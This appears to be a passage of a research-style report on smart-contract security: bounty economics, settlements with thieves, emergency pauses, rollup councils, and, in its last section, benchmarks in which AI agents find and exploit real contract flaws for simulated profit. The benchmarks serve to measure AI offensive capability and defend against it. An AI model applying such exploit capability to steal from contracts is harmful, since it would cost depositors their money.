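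Tying the bounty to deposits can also give researchers a reason to delay reporting a flaw. Suppose the bounty is 10% of deposits, and a researcher finds a flaw when the protocol holds $20 million. Reporting it immediately earns $2 million. If the researcher expects deposits to reach $100 million within a year, waiting would earn $10 million, so it pays to wait if there is more than a 20% chance that nobody else will find the flaw first. During that time, a thief could steal all the deposits. Capping the bounty would reduce the incentive to wait, but it would also lose some of the benefit of scaling the bounty with deposits.

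samczsun's broader complaint is that a bounty is passive, because the developers can only hope that a white hat finds the flaw before a thief does.

Immunefi reports that 93.9% of the bounty programmes that had run for at least five years on its platform had paid for at least one critical flaw. If such flaws turn up at a steady random rate, each programme pays for roughly one every two years. So researchers evidently keep looking at long-running protocols and find critical flaws. But Immunefi profits from bounties, and the figure leaves out programmes that closed early. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws were in old code, or whether thieves would have found them.

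Pierce (2025), writing on the security mailing list Dailydave, proposed that companies pay into shared bounties for the software they depend on. A finder could use a cryptographic proof to show that an exploit works without revealing it, which would ease the problem of trust. The size of an unclaimed bounty would give customers an estimate of what an attack costs.

Protocols could offer larger bounties by pooling their money. If 100 protocols like the one above each contributed $350,000, the pool would hold $35 million, enough to outbid the thief, but it could pay that much only once. At Immunefi's rate of critical flaws, 100 protocols would produce about 50 claims a year. Most would presumably deserve much less than $35 million, since Immunefi's payments across all its programmes total only a little over three times that amount. A pool might therefore work if it saved its largest rewards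 for flaws that threaten nearly all of a protocol's deposits, but its members would have to agree on which flaws those are.

### Paying for a disagreement between programs

Breidenbach and colleagues proposed a design called Hydra to make small bounties more effective. Several programmers independently write the same contract, ideally in different programming languages. A coordinating contract holds the money and passes each request to every version. If all the versions give the same answer, the coordinator acts on it. Otherwise, it cancels the transaction, pays a bounty to whoever sent the request and switches to an emergency mode for returning the deposits.

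A thief now needs a flaw that makes every version give the same wrong answer. Someone who finds a flaw in only one version can claim the bounty immediately, or keep quiet and look for a matching flaw in the others. If anyone else claims the bounty in the meantime, the contract stops and whoever waited gets nothing.

How small the bounty can be depends on the exploit gap, which is how many times likelier an input is to break at least one version than to break the whole system. Let α be the speed at which honest people find flaws, divided by the thief's speed. The thief's chance of finding a complete exploit before an honest person claims is 1/(α × gap + 1). Claiming the bounty is therefore the better choice if

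bounty > balance / (α × gap + 1)

If a contract holds $100 million and honest searchers are as fast as the thief, a $5 million bounty would be enough at a gap of 19. Breidenbach and colleagues calculated an average gap of 4,400 from an old NASA experiment with sets of three programs. At that gap, the bounty could be about $23,000. The formula applies to someone who has found only a partial flaw, but anyone with a complete exploit faces the same choice as before.

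A thief could also cheat, because claims on a blockchain are visible before they are final. They could keep a partial flaw secret, watch for somebody else's claim and pay a higher fee to have their own processed first. The thief would then lose nothing by keeping quiet. Breidenbach and colleagues therefore designed a way to hide a claim inside what looks like an ordinary payment and reveal it later.

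According to "Enter the Hydra", Hydra would probably have prevented six of nine well-known contract failures, including The DAO. When three of its authors each wrote a version of the same contract, they found several bugs in every version but none that affected all three. That is encouraging, but the paper also cites earlier experiments in which separate programmers made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. If the specification is wrong, every version may also contain the same error.

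Hydra also has more practical limits. Its tool could handle 76% of the contracts then in use on Ethereum. Running several versions costs more than running one, and a mistake in the coordinator could expose the whole system. Hydra also stops the service whenever the versions disagree, which suits a savings contract better than an exchange during a market crash. The Hydra contract deployed on Ethereum carried a bounty of just $3,000, so it did little to test the approach against well-paid attackers.

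### Permission to rescue money

A white hat who notices a theft in progress can sometimes save the remaining money by taking it first. In August 2022, more than 300 addresses drained over $186 million from the Nomad bridge. Security Alliance (2024), a coalition of security researchers, says its early members helped recover $38.8 million from people who had taken it to protect it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported that during attacks related to the exchange Curve in July 2023, a rescuer took about $5.4 million before the thieves could and returned it.

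On the blockchain, a rescue of this kind looks like a theft. The rescuer has no time to ask for permission and temporarily holds strangers' money. Security Alliance's *Public SEAL Whitehat Safe Harbor Agreement* lets a protocol give permission in advance. It applies only while somebody is exploiting the protocol, and the rescuer must send the money to an address the protocol has chosen. The protocol also sets the reward beforehand. The lawyers Pettigrove and Bacina give the example of 10% of the rescued funds, up to $1 million. Users accept the arrangement through the website's terms of service, so they agree in advance to give up part of their deposits, though only in an emergency.

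Security Alliance lists Uniswap, Balancer and the prediction market Polymarket among the adopters of the agreement. It doesn't protect white hats who exploit a flaw when no attack is under way, and they have to report the flaw instead. Even during an attack, the agreement cannot prevent criminal charges for conduct outside its terms, and Security Alliance warns that it is unclear how far courts would enforce it. White hats who face legal threats after acting in good faith can apply to a defence fund for help with lawyers' fees.

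### Letting the thief keep a tenth

Protocols also commonly bargain with thieves after a theft, asking them to return 90% and calling the rest a bounty. In 2022 the wallet company Slope offered 10% and promised to stop investigating if the thief accepted within 48 hours, according to The Block's *Slope Wallet says it will pay 10% bounty* (2022). After KyberSwap lost $47 million in 2023, the thief announced that negotiations would follow, and the protocol offered about $4.7 million, according to The Block's *KyberSwap offers 10% bounty to hacker following $47 million exploit*.

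Thieves sometimes agree to return stolen money for a bounty. The lending protocol Loopscale lost $5.8 million in April 2025, and The Block's *Loopscale's exploiter willing to accept bounty offer following $5.8 million hack* (2025) reported that the thief was willing to return the money in exchange for about a tenth of it. But Curve's thief did not return all the money by the first deadline, and Curve then offered $1.85 million to anyone who could identify the thief, according to Blockworks' *Curve Finance offers $1.85M reward to identify attacker*.

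In November 2026, Chainflip offered its thief 10% and threatened legal action. Stone (2026) reported in *Chainflip Hack* that the deadline passed with no return announced. The thief had little reason to meet the deadline, because within nine minutes of emptying the Ethereum vault they had put 2,909 ether, worth roughly $5 million, into Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where coins came from (Chainflip, *Incident Report*, 2026). On 3 December, Hydration and the blockchain ApeChain, which had lost about $9.87 million, also offered their thieves 10%. White put the word "bounty" in quotation marks when reporting both offers.

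For depositors who have just been robbed, getting 90% back is obviously better than getting nothing. The trouble is what the custom tells the next person who finds a flaw. Return to the protocol with $100 million in deposits and a $5 million treasury, and suppose that a settlement really does remove the risk of punishment:

| Expected penalty for keeping the money | Report the flaw | Steal and try to keep it | Steal, then settle for 10% |
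|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $28 million | $5 million | $2 million | $10 million |

The finder in the first row steals whether or not settlements are customary, and a settlement at least gives that person some chance to reconsider. The finder in the second row would have reported the flaw out of fear, but the prospect of a settlement makes theft the better choice. The custom therefore rewards theft by some people whom a bounty could otherwise have persuaded to report the flaw.

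In practice, a settlement is less safe for a thief than it looks in the table, because a protocol can promise not to sue or assist the police but cannot bind a prosecutor. Still, settlements can be far more generous than bounties. The Liquid Network hackers kept $47 million, nearly five times what Wormhole paid satya0x. A protocol could remove this incentive to steal by promising white hats at least as much as it would let a thief keep, but most can't afford to. Wormhole came close in 2022, when it offered $10 million both to the thief who had robbed it and to anyone who reported a critical flaw.

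### Reports written by AI

A bounty also gives people a reason to submit worthless reports, and in 2025 AI made these take almost no effort to produce. If a made-up report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a $50,000 bounty, it is worth $50 on average to the sender. The sender can now generate hundreds of them, and developers have to read them all.

The effects of AI-generated bug reports are best documented in ordinary software projects. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer tool that many other programs rely on. LWN, a free-software news site, reported that he asked people to disclose their use of AI, banned offenders and tried shaming them in public. People stopped admitting they used AI or opened new accounts. Curl ended its bounty in early 2026. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) describes similar trouble at the software project Nextcloud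 and at the bounty platform Bugcrowd, which introduced stricter limits on bulk submissions.

Then the reports to curl improved. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports had stopped being a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them identified a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the flood. Developers from more than 20 other projects told him they were seeing the same trend. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, according to a Stenberg post quoted by Willison (2026). At the same confirmation rate, about one report a week would identify a real vulnerability.

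Removing the money may have reduced the number of junk reports, and Google's experience fits that explanation. In October 2026, Google suspended its bounty for open-source software, which had paid up to $31,337 per flaw, until 2027. It said that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). But AI tools were also improving while curl's reports got better, and curl had moved its reporting to a different platform and back again. The two cases alone cannot separate the effect of removing the money from the effects of these other changes.

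Platforms can discourage junk reports without giving up payment. Sherlock, for example, makes finders put down a stake before they submit a report. If the sender of the made-up report had to risk $100, a report worth $50 on average would no longer be worth sending. The same stake would barely matter to a researcher with even a 50% chance of being right about a $50,000 flaw. But a large stake could shut out poorer researchers, and anyone who puts one down would need to trust the platform to judge their report fairly.

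Confirmed reports to Immunefi, a smart-contract bounty platform, were also rising in July 2026, according to The Block, though it is unclear how much of this was due to AI. More searchers should also make it riskier for a researcher to hold back a flaw until deposits grow and the bounty is bigger, because somebody else may report it and be paid first. Stenberg describes people sending in detailed duplicates of each other's reports.

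There are now too few people to deal with the reports. Stenberg expected curl to publish a record of close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and said the team was still adding flaws as it fixed old ones and built features. Some projects have nobody to spare for the extra work. Thieves can use the same AI tools and may find the same flaws before anyone reads the reports.

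## Repairing or stopping a system under attack

After a theft, developers can usually work out what was wrong with a contract. Knowing this helps depositors only if somebody can still fix the contract, stop it or withdraw the money. Many people who build on blockchains would rather nobody had these powers, and they have argued about them since 2016, when a thief robbed The DAO.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects to fund, and a smart contract on Ethereum held the money. By late May 2016 the fund had raised 11.5 million ether, which was worth about $150 million and made up roughly 15% of all ether in existence.

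On 27 May, three researchers asked that The DAO fund nothing until its developers had fixed its voting rules. Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016) set out seven weaknesses in those rules. For example, a large investor could wait until voting was almost over and then push through a self-serving proposal before anyone else had time to leave. To withdraw ether, an investor first had to split off into a "child" fund that ran the same code, and an attacker could follow them into it and block their exit. The researchers proposed instant withdrawals and a grace period after each vote.

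The thief used a different flaw, reentrancy (the piggy-bank mistake), which was also already known. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), published on the day of the theft, notes that an audit of Ethereum's software and a recent blog post had both described it. The designer of Solidity had even reviewed The DAO's code. On 12 June, five days before the theft, The DAO's promoters announced that this kind of bug put "No DAO funds at risk", according to R Street Institute's *Lessons from the downfall of a $150M crowdfunded experiment in decentralized governance*.

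On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in the split function to take more than 3.5 million ether, worth about $50 million. The split moved the ether into a child fund, where the rules held it for 27 days. If the rules had allowed instant withdrawals, as the researchers had wanted, the attacker could have withdrawn the ether at once. But the waiting period also trapped honest investors, since anyone who split off to escape would be held in a fund with the same flaw.

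Ethereum's participants used the time to debate two responses. Miners, who then ran the computers that added blocks, could freeze the money by refusing the thief's transactions. Alternatively, everyone could switch to new software that moved the money back to the investors, a step called a hard fork. Most chose the fork and carried it out in July. Those who refused kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic.

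### Whether code is law

The objectors held that "code is law", meaning that a contract's code is the whole agreement and its results are final. On this view, the thief had not broken the agreement. Hacking Distributed took the point seriously, because The DAO had no written specification of what it was supposed to do apart from its code. The post also asked what advantage smart contracts would have over paper ones if people could reverse them. Yet it called the prospect of watching a thief drain the fund depressing, and saw no outcome that would please everyone.

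Todd, in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, worried more about who was deciding on the bailout. Many of Ethereum's core developers had their own money at stake. He also worried that once the developers had shown they could freeze funds, they would find it harder to refuse an FBI agent asking for help with another theft, or a foreign government with a pretext for seizing somebody's money.

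The investors got their money back, and it is hard to believe they had knowingly agreed to lose it. But Todd was right that the power would remain. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 blockchains, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with small changes.

### The Parity freeze

In November 2017, a second disaster showed how unusual the rescue of The DAO had been. A thief had already robbed users of Parity's wallets that July. The company's next version of the wallet consisted of many small contracts that nobody could update and that relied on one shared library for most of their code. Ethereum had a command at the time that permanently disabled a contract, and a user ran it on the library, allegedly by accident.

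The 584 wallets that depended on the library stopped working, and $152 million became unreachable. Nobody had stolen the money, so there was no thief to bargain with, and this time there was no fork to recover it. *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure in Cryptocurrencies* suggests that the loss, only 0.5% of all ether, was too small for other people to care about. It adds that Ethereum now has so many uses that victims can no longer hope for a fork.

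Smaller blockchains still use hard forks to recover stolen funds. In December 2025, about 30 days after the Balancer theft, participants in Gnosis Chain approved a hard fork to recover $9.4 million. Most protocols cannot count on a hard fork, so their developers have built their own emergency powers.

### Pauses and freezes

A pause switch lets somebody stop all or part of a protocol while developers work out what is happening. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that emergency powers could have helped in 601 of them. Somebody used such powers in 130. Elem and Talmon checked 52 cases closely and scored how well each response contained the damage, apparently by the share of the money it saved.

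| Who had to act | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council with limited powers | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The last row greatly overstates how well voting stops thieves. Its five cases include The DAO and Gnosis, where something else had already trapped the money and participants had time to decide what to do with it. Elem and Talmon recommend councils as the best compromise, but nine cases is a small sample, and the councils and keyholders responded to different thefts.

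When a theft takes a single transaction, even a response within half an hour is too late to stop it, and a pause can save only the funds the thief has not yet taken. After an attacker emptied one market of the Cork protocol in May 2025, the team paused the others within about an hour. In the Balancer theft, the developers paused the newest pools, but their power to pause older pools had expired. Balancer had designed that power to lapse after a fixed period so that depositors would eventually not have to trust anyone. Elem and Talmon suggest that such powers should lapse only after security milestones, such as a long bug bounty without a critical finding. Choosing the milestone would be difficult, because Balancer's flaw went unexploited for about four years.

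The same switch can lock up honest depositors' money. A thief who steals the key could hold a protocol to ransom, and a court could order the key's holder to use the switch. Bitcoin's developers once had an alert system that could suspend transactions, and abandoned it over concerns like these. Some protocols limit the power instead, such as the exchange Curve, whose emergency council can stop the issue of new tokens but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals. The operators of BNB Chain stopped the entire blockchain during a $570 million bridge theft in October 2022, which also halted everyone else's transactions.

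Freezing only the thief's account does less harm to bystanders but is easier to get around. After the Balancer theft, the blockchain Sonic froze the suspected accounts within two hours. The freeze blocked ordinary transfers but not signed permissions, so the attacker authorised a different account to move the money, and 78.5% of it was lost. A freeze worked better after the Cetus theft, when the operators of the blockchain Sui blocked $162 million of the roughly $220 million stolen. Operators with 90.9% of the voting stake then approved the software change needed to return it. The vote gave the recovery some legitimacy but also showed that a large enough majority can take money out of an account.

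### Caps, delays and upgrade keys

Developers can also limit the damage in advance with a deposit cap, which restricts how much money a new protocol may hold. In the earlier example, a contract gains $10 million a year and has a flaw that thieves take two years on average to find. A $5 million cap would reduce the expected loss from $20 million to about $4.4 million. However, a capped protocol has to turn away customers, and its survival while there is little to steal is weak evidence that raising the cap is safe.

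A limit on withdrawals slows a theft, which leaves time to pause the protocol. Suppose a protocol holding $100 million lets out at most $5 million an hour. It would lose up to $2.5 million if keyholders took 30 minutes to pause it, and up to $7.5 million if a council took 90 minutes. A vote would take too long, because the thief could take everything in 20 hours. The limit also slows honest depositors who want to withdraw quickly. An attacker who steals the power to set the limit can remove it, much as the attackers at Drift changed its settings.

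A compulsory delay between a decision and its effect guards against the abuse of such stolen powers. Depositors can withdraw before a hostile change takes effect, or the developers can cancel it. But a delay helps only if somebody notices the danger in time, and hostile changes can look harmless. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reported that in 2023 an attacker used a malicious proposal to obtain 1.2 million votes in Tornado Cash's governance, where there were about 700,000 legitimate votes. A delay also holds up urgent repairs, so protocols often let an emergency council skip it. This makes the council a more attractive target.

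An upgrade key can do the most good, because it lets developers repair the flaw itself, but it can also do the most harm. In October 2024 thieves compromised the hardware wallets of people who controlled Radiant Capital, a lending protocol, and took about $50 million. The thieves did not need a mistake in the contracts, because control of the keys was enough to take the money. The theft began at 15:46 UTC. Radiant's council had paused the protocol on three blockchains by 17:40 and removed the compromised signers by 22:10.

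StakeWise, which issues tokens backed by staked ether, used similar powers to help its users. Its emergency group destroyed tokens in the Balancer thief's account and reissued them to its own account, recovering $20.7 million. The group could have done the same to any honest holder. The team then started a vote to give up this power, which would reassure holders but leave nobody able to recover tokens this way after another theft.

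### Checks that cancel a bad transaction

A run-time check works without anyone having to react. Developers write a rule that must always hold, and the contract tests it during every transaction. If a transaction breaks the rule, the network cancels it and undoes its changes. Formal verification, by contrast, tries to prove before launch that no transaction can break the rule.

A programmer who had never heard of reentrancy could still give the piggy bank a rule that it must hold at least as many coins as it owes. After the attacker's hundred withdrawals, it holds no coins and owes 99, so the check fails and all hundred payments are undone.

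Daejun Park, a researcher at the investment firm a16z crypto, wants protocols to adopt such checks widely and replace "code is law" with "spec is law". Park argues that "almost every exploit to date would have tripped one of these checks", according to DL News' *A16z Crypto wants DeFi to ditch ‘code is law’*. This answers the old complaint that The DAO had no specification. But the right rule is much easier to write after a theft than before one. Gonçalo Magalhães of Immunefi told DL News that developers can't write checks for attacks they don't anticipate, and that every check makes transactions more expensive. Felix Wilhelm of the security firm Asymmetric Research said that for many real thefts it is hard or impossible to write a rule that stops the thief without also stopping ordinary users. Wilhelm added that in practice the checks often only limit the loss or raise an alarm.

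The check would also miss some thefts. A rule inside KelpDAO's bridge could have compared the tokens the bridge released with the tokens locked on the other blockchain, but its information about that blockchain came from the same verifier that the attackers had fooled.

The security company Phylax moves the checks out of the contract. Since January 2026, the operator that orders transactions on Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, has been able to test each transaction against rules registered by protocols and drop any transaction that breaks a rule. Elem and Talmon say this produces no false positives. That is true only if the rules are right, because a badly written rule would block honest withdrawals every time. The scheme also gives the operator new power over which transactions go through, and users must trust it to apply the rules.

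### When the code deserves more trust than the council

Linea is a rollup, a network that processes transactions cheaply and reports the results to Ethereum, where a contract holds the users' deposits. A proof system checks that the reports are correct. If the proof system has a bug, a thief could submit a false report and withdraw other people's money, so most rollups have kept a council that can overrule the proof system.

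Ethereum's developers describe three stages by which a rollup gives up this protection. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) defines the first two. At stage 0, a simple majority of the council can overrule the proof system, which is therefore only advisory. At stage 1, overruling it takes at least 75% of the council, and enough members to block a decision must come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup. L2BEAT, a site that rates rollups, also expects rollups at this stage to give users seven days to leave before an unwelcome upgrade. At stage 2, the council can step in only when there is a provable bug. Optimism's *the endgame for decentralization in the op ecosystem is stage 2* gives the example of a rollup with two independent proof systems, where the council may decide only when the two systems disagree.

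Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, worked out when each stage is safest. He assumed that each council member has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, and is as likely to fail by blocking a good decision as by approving a bad one (U.Today, *Vitalik Buterin Issues Crucial Reminder About Ethereum Rollups*, 2025). For simplicity, the figures below treat a failed member as doing both, and treat the stage 2 council as powerless. They are based on a 1% chance that the proof system fails.

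| Stage | What it takes to overrule the proof system | Chance that the rollup fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 council members | 0.27% |
| 1 | 6 of 8 council members | 0.04% |
| 2 | Nobody can | 1% |

A stage 1 rollup can fail in two ways. In the first, the proof system fails when at least three of the eight members have also failed, leaving too few to correct it. The chance of this is 1% × 3.8%, or 0.038%. In the second, six or more members fail and overrule a working proof system, which has a chance of about 0.002%. Stage 1 is safest here because a disaster nearly always requires both the code and several people to fail.

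On these assumptions, a rollup should move to stage 2 only when the chance that its proof system fails is below about 1 in 41,000. If the chance is above about 7%, the rollup is safest at stage 0. Buterin's warning against moving to stage 2 too early follows from the first figure.

The threshold depends almost entirely on the members failing independently, but one attack can compromise several signers, as happened at Radiant. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the whole council fails together, perhaps because everyone uses the same wallet. The threshold then rises from 1 in 41,000 to about 1 in 100, and stage 2 makes sense much sooner. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and L2BEAT calls them subjective. It also notes that removing human control improves security only once the people are a bigger risk than the bugs. A council that needs six signatures may also respond slowly,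 so Buterin would let a single member delay withdrawals.

Few rollups have moved quickly toward stage 2. In February 2026, Buterin wrote that progress had been "far slower and more difficult than originally expected" (quoted in Kim, 2026).

### Tornado Cash and the BN254 warning

Tornado Cash has no council that could overrule its contracts. It mixes deposits so that outsiders cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. To withdraw, a user gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. These proofs rely on an elliptic curve called BN254. Anyone who could forge a proof could withdraw money they had never deposited.

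Two Ethereum Foundation researchers, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso, issued the warning on 6 December 2026. They wrote that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", even against ordinary computers, but did not publish the weakness. They told users to withdraw the roughly $491 million in Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts. White also counted $87 million in Railgun and $9 million in Privacy Pools, two other privacy services that use BN254. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) cites a lower figure for Tornado Cash of $444 million, covering its four main pools. Users withdrew about $7.4 million in the first three hours, a rate at which emptying the pools would take about a week.

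It is unclear how practical an attack would be, and outsiders could not judge this without knowing the weakness. Drake saw a "material chance" that one forged proof could drain Tornado Cash, and that the computing would cost far less than the sum it held. He advised people to assume that well-resourced attackers could do it. But the official warning gave no cost and included the advice "do not panic and do not rush", which suggests that the researchers did not expect a theft within hours. No one had reported an attack.

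The advice to stay calm is also hard for depositors to follow, because a forged withdrawal takes money from the common pool and whoever withdraws last bears the risk. Withdrawing carelessly is dangerous too. The researchers warned users about fake recovery services that would ask for the secret note needed to withdraw.

Other projects that use BN254 are better placed if they can switch to a different proof system. Some rollups also rely on the curve, and a council could protect their users until they switch. Running two proof systems would not help if both used BN254, because they could fail together.

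The foundation said that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe (Abrams, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, 2026). But Buterin said that a government might be able to attack a different curve, BLS12-381, which Ethereum's own operators use to sign blocks (EconoTimes, *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures*, 2026). Ethereum had not yet chosen a replacement or a deadline for switching.

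### When a repair reveals the flaw

Even when developers can fix a flaw, the fix may show thieves where it is. Blockchain software is public, so anyone can compare the new version with the old one. Many projects also copy each other's code, so the first project to repair a shared flaw exposes the others to attack.

*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure in Cryptocurrencies* describes how researchers handled flaws in a library written for research into private payments. In 2017 they found the flaws in Zcoin, a currency that used the library, and later discovered more than 1,600 public copies of the code. They could not warn so many people in confidence, so they narrowed the list to fewer than ten actual currencies and told only the four projects they trusted. When one project's repair revealed the flaw, thieves exploited it in another currency. Thieves also attacked Zcoin itself, because its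 users were slow to install the new version.

Developers therefore sometimes disguise repairs. In 2018, Bitcoin's developers found that a bug that could crash computers on the network could also let somebody create coins. They announced only the crash risk, which gave users a good reason to upgrade without alerting thieves that they could create coins. After finding another flaw in 2014, the developers made small, inconspicuous changes and didn't disclose the flaw for about ten months, until more than 95% of miners had upgraded.

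Disguising a repair protects a project's own users better than it protects users of other projects with the same flaw. Monero's developers quietly repaired a flaw that let people create coins, and then privately told the developers of other currencies that shared it. Somebody immediately used the flaw to create 693 million coins in one of those currencies, Bytecoin. Users who learn that developers misled them, even for good reasons, may also be less likely to believe the next announcement.

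Repairs to a blockchain's own software also spread slowly, because thousands of people each have to install them. In 2019 the security firm SRLabs reported a flaw in Parity's Ethereum software that let anyone crash a computer running it. A month after the public alert, about 40% of the Parity machines visible on the network still had the flaw, according to SRLabs' *Blockchain Security*. Parity had not marked the update as critical, so machines on the default settings never downloaded it. By contrast, the developers of the currency IOTA were able to fix a serious weakness within about a month of learning of it because one organisation largely controlled the network.

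Thieves may now need much less time to understand a flaw. In July 2026, researchers disclosed that some Coldcard hardware wallets, devices that store private keys, had generated secrets that were too easy to guess. Bitcoin Optech (2026) reported that several developers immediately reproduced the attack using leading AI models. It advised owners to assume that thieves were already using the attack and to move their money. A disguised repair that takes ten months to spread, like Bitcoin's, would be far riskier if thieves could use an AI model to examine every code change.

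## AI systems as attackers of smart contracts

A contract that has gone years without a theft has survived human attackers, but skilled humans are expensive. Suppose such a contract holds $50,000 and has a 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. A specialist would need a week to check it, which costs $5,000, and the expected gain is only $2,500, so the search isn't worth it. Suppose an AI system can search the same code for $3 and finds such a flaw half the time. The expected gain is then $1,250, so the search is well worth running, even though the contract hasn't changed. Its years without a theft mostly reflected the cost of hiring a specialist.

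The claim that constant attack makes systems safer assumes that later attackers are no more capable than earlier ones (premise 6). The model of attack and repair gives an idea of what happens when they are more capable. Its slow system had 12 hidden flaws and two thefts a year. If AI makes both friends and thieves four times faster at finding flaws, the number of hidden flaws eventually falls to 3. Thieves find three of the nine surplus flaws, which raises thefts to four or five in the first year before they return to two a year. If only the thieves get faster, thefts settle at four a year.

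### Replaying past thefts

In December 2025 Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a test of how well AI agents exploit smart contracts. An agent here is a language model that can run programs and work through many steps on its own. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built the test from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Each agent had an hour with a private copy of the blockchain, and passed if it gained at least 0.1 units of the chain's currency. With eight attempts each, ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts (51%) and took $550 million in simulated money.

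The models may have read about many of these thefts during training. Three models together exploited 19 of 34 contracts that were robbed after March 2025, too recently to appear in their training data. A year earlier, agents had exploited only 2% of such contracts. The 19 exploits were worth up to $4.6 million, though two contracts accounted for 92% of that.

Every contract in the test had a flaw, but a thief has to find the flawed ones. So Xiao and colleagues also ran two agents on 2,849 recently launched BNB Chain contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. In one contract, a function that should only have calculated a reward also credited the caller with tokens. The other contract did not check who was entitled to collect certain fees.

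A thief running the cheaper agent, GPT-5, would have spent $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and made a profit of only $218. But costs were falling quickly. Over four generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the amount of text the model had to process for each successful exploit fell by about 70%. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second contract, and four days after their agents found its flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

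A newer version of the test gave much stronger results. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 12 exploits reported since the start of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. One of the 12 was Truebit, whose flaw had gone unexploited for about five years, and only one other model in the comparison succeeded on it. These scores are already dated, because Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 with modestly better results on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

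Mythos Preview also found a flaw in OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for decades, although its developers are known for searching their own code. The flaw's age is less surprising given Ozment and Schechter's figures, which imply that OpenBSD had about 130 flaws when their study began in 1998. If people had kept finding them at the rate the study estimated, about two would still have been hidden in 2026.

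The price of finding such a flaw has changed. Bankless' *Is DeFi's Security Model Broken?* puts the cost of finding a 25-year-old bug, apparently this one, at $50. That figure may cover only the successful run. In the BNB Chain search, a run cost $1.22, but the cost per flaw found was $1,738 because nearly all the runs found nothing.

### Why other tests gave lower scores

OpenAI released EVMbench in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the auditor OtterSec. It tests AI agents on 120 flaws from 40 Code4rena audits. The best agents found 45.6% of the flaws and scored 72.2% at exploiting a selected subset. EVMbench concludes that finding a flaw was the main difficulty and that exploiting it was comparatively easy.

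*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the test with more combinations of models and tools and found similar scores of 47.5% for finding flaws and 61.1% for exploiting them. It also tested agents on 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, which the models could not have seen in training. The best agent identified the flaw in 65% of the cases it completed. But when five agents each tried to exploit all 22, none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code, gave up after failed transactions, or could not put the necessary steps together.

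A third test, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), came out in June. It drew on 541 real incidents and had three tasks. The leading combination, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 37.5% for finding flaws, 43.7% for exploiting them and 23.4% for repairing them.

The results for exploitation look contradictory until one compares what the agents had to do:

| Test | Conditions | Best result |
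|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, recent thefts | Large starting balance, eight attempts | 19 of 34, by three models together |
| SCONE-bench, 2026 thefts | Eight attempts | 12 of 12 |
| EVMbench, repeated | Selected audit findings on a blank test blockchain | 61.1% of the points |
| Real incidents, Peng and colleagues | No hints, one attempt of up to six hours | 0 of 110, by five agents |
| CyberChainBench | Type and location of the flaw given, 30 minutes | 43.7% of the real thief's profit, on average |

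Repeated attempts greatly increase an agent's chance of success. An agent that succeeds one time in five has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Starting money also matters. In the original SCONE-bench, agents began with a million units of the chain's currency, while the agents in the 22 real incidents had to arrange their own funds, for example through flash loans.

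Better models explain some of the gap, since the 110 failures came before Mythos Preview's test. But other Claude models also exploited some of the contracts from the 2026 thefts in SCONE-bench, so the test conditions probably explain much of the failures. A real thief can also help the agent. With hints from a person, one agent's exploit score on EVMbench rose from 65.2% to 95.7%. The failures are therefore weak evidence that thieves cannot profit from AI.

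Some of the higher scores may be partly due to models having seen the flaws in training. OpenZeppelin (2026) pointed out that the leading models had probably been trained on many of the audit reports behind EVMbench. It also judged at least four of the benchmark's "high severity" flaws to be impossible to exploit. On CyberChainBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.3% at finding flaws in older incidents but 20.9% in those from 2025 onward. Its score for exploiting them fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Some of the newer incidents may also have been in the training data, because OpenZeppelin puts the training cutoff for Opus 4.6, another of the models tested, at May 2025.

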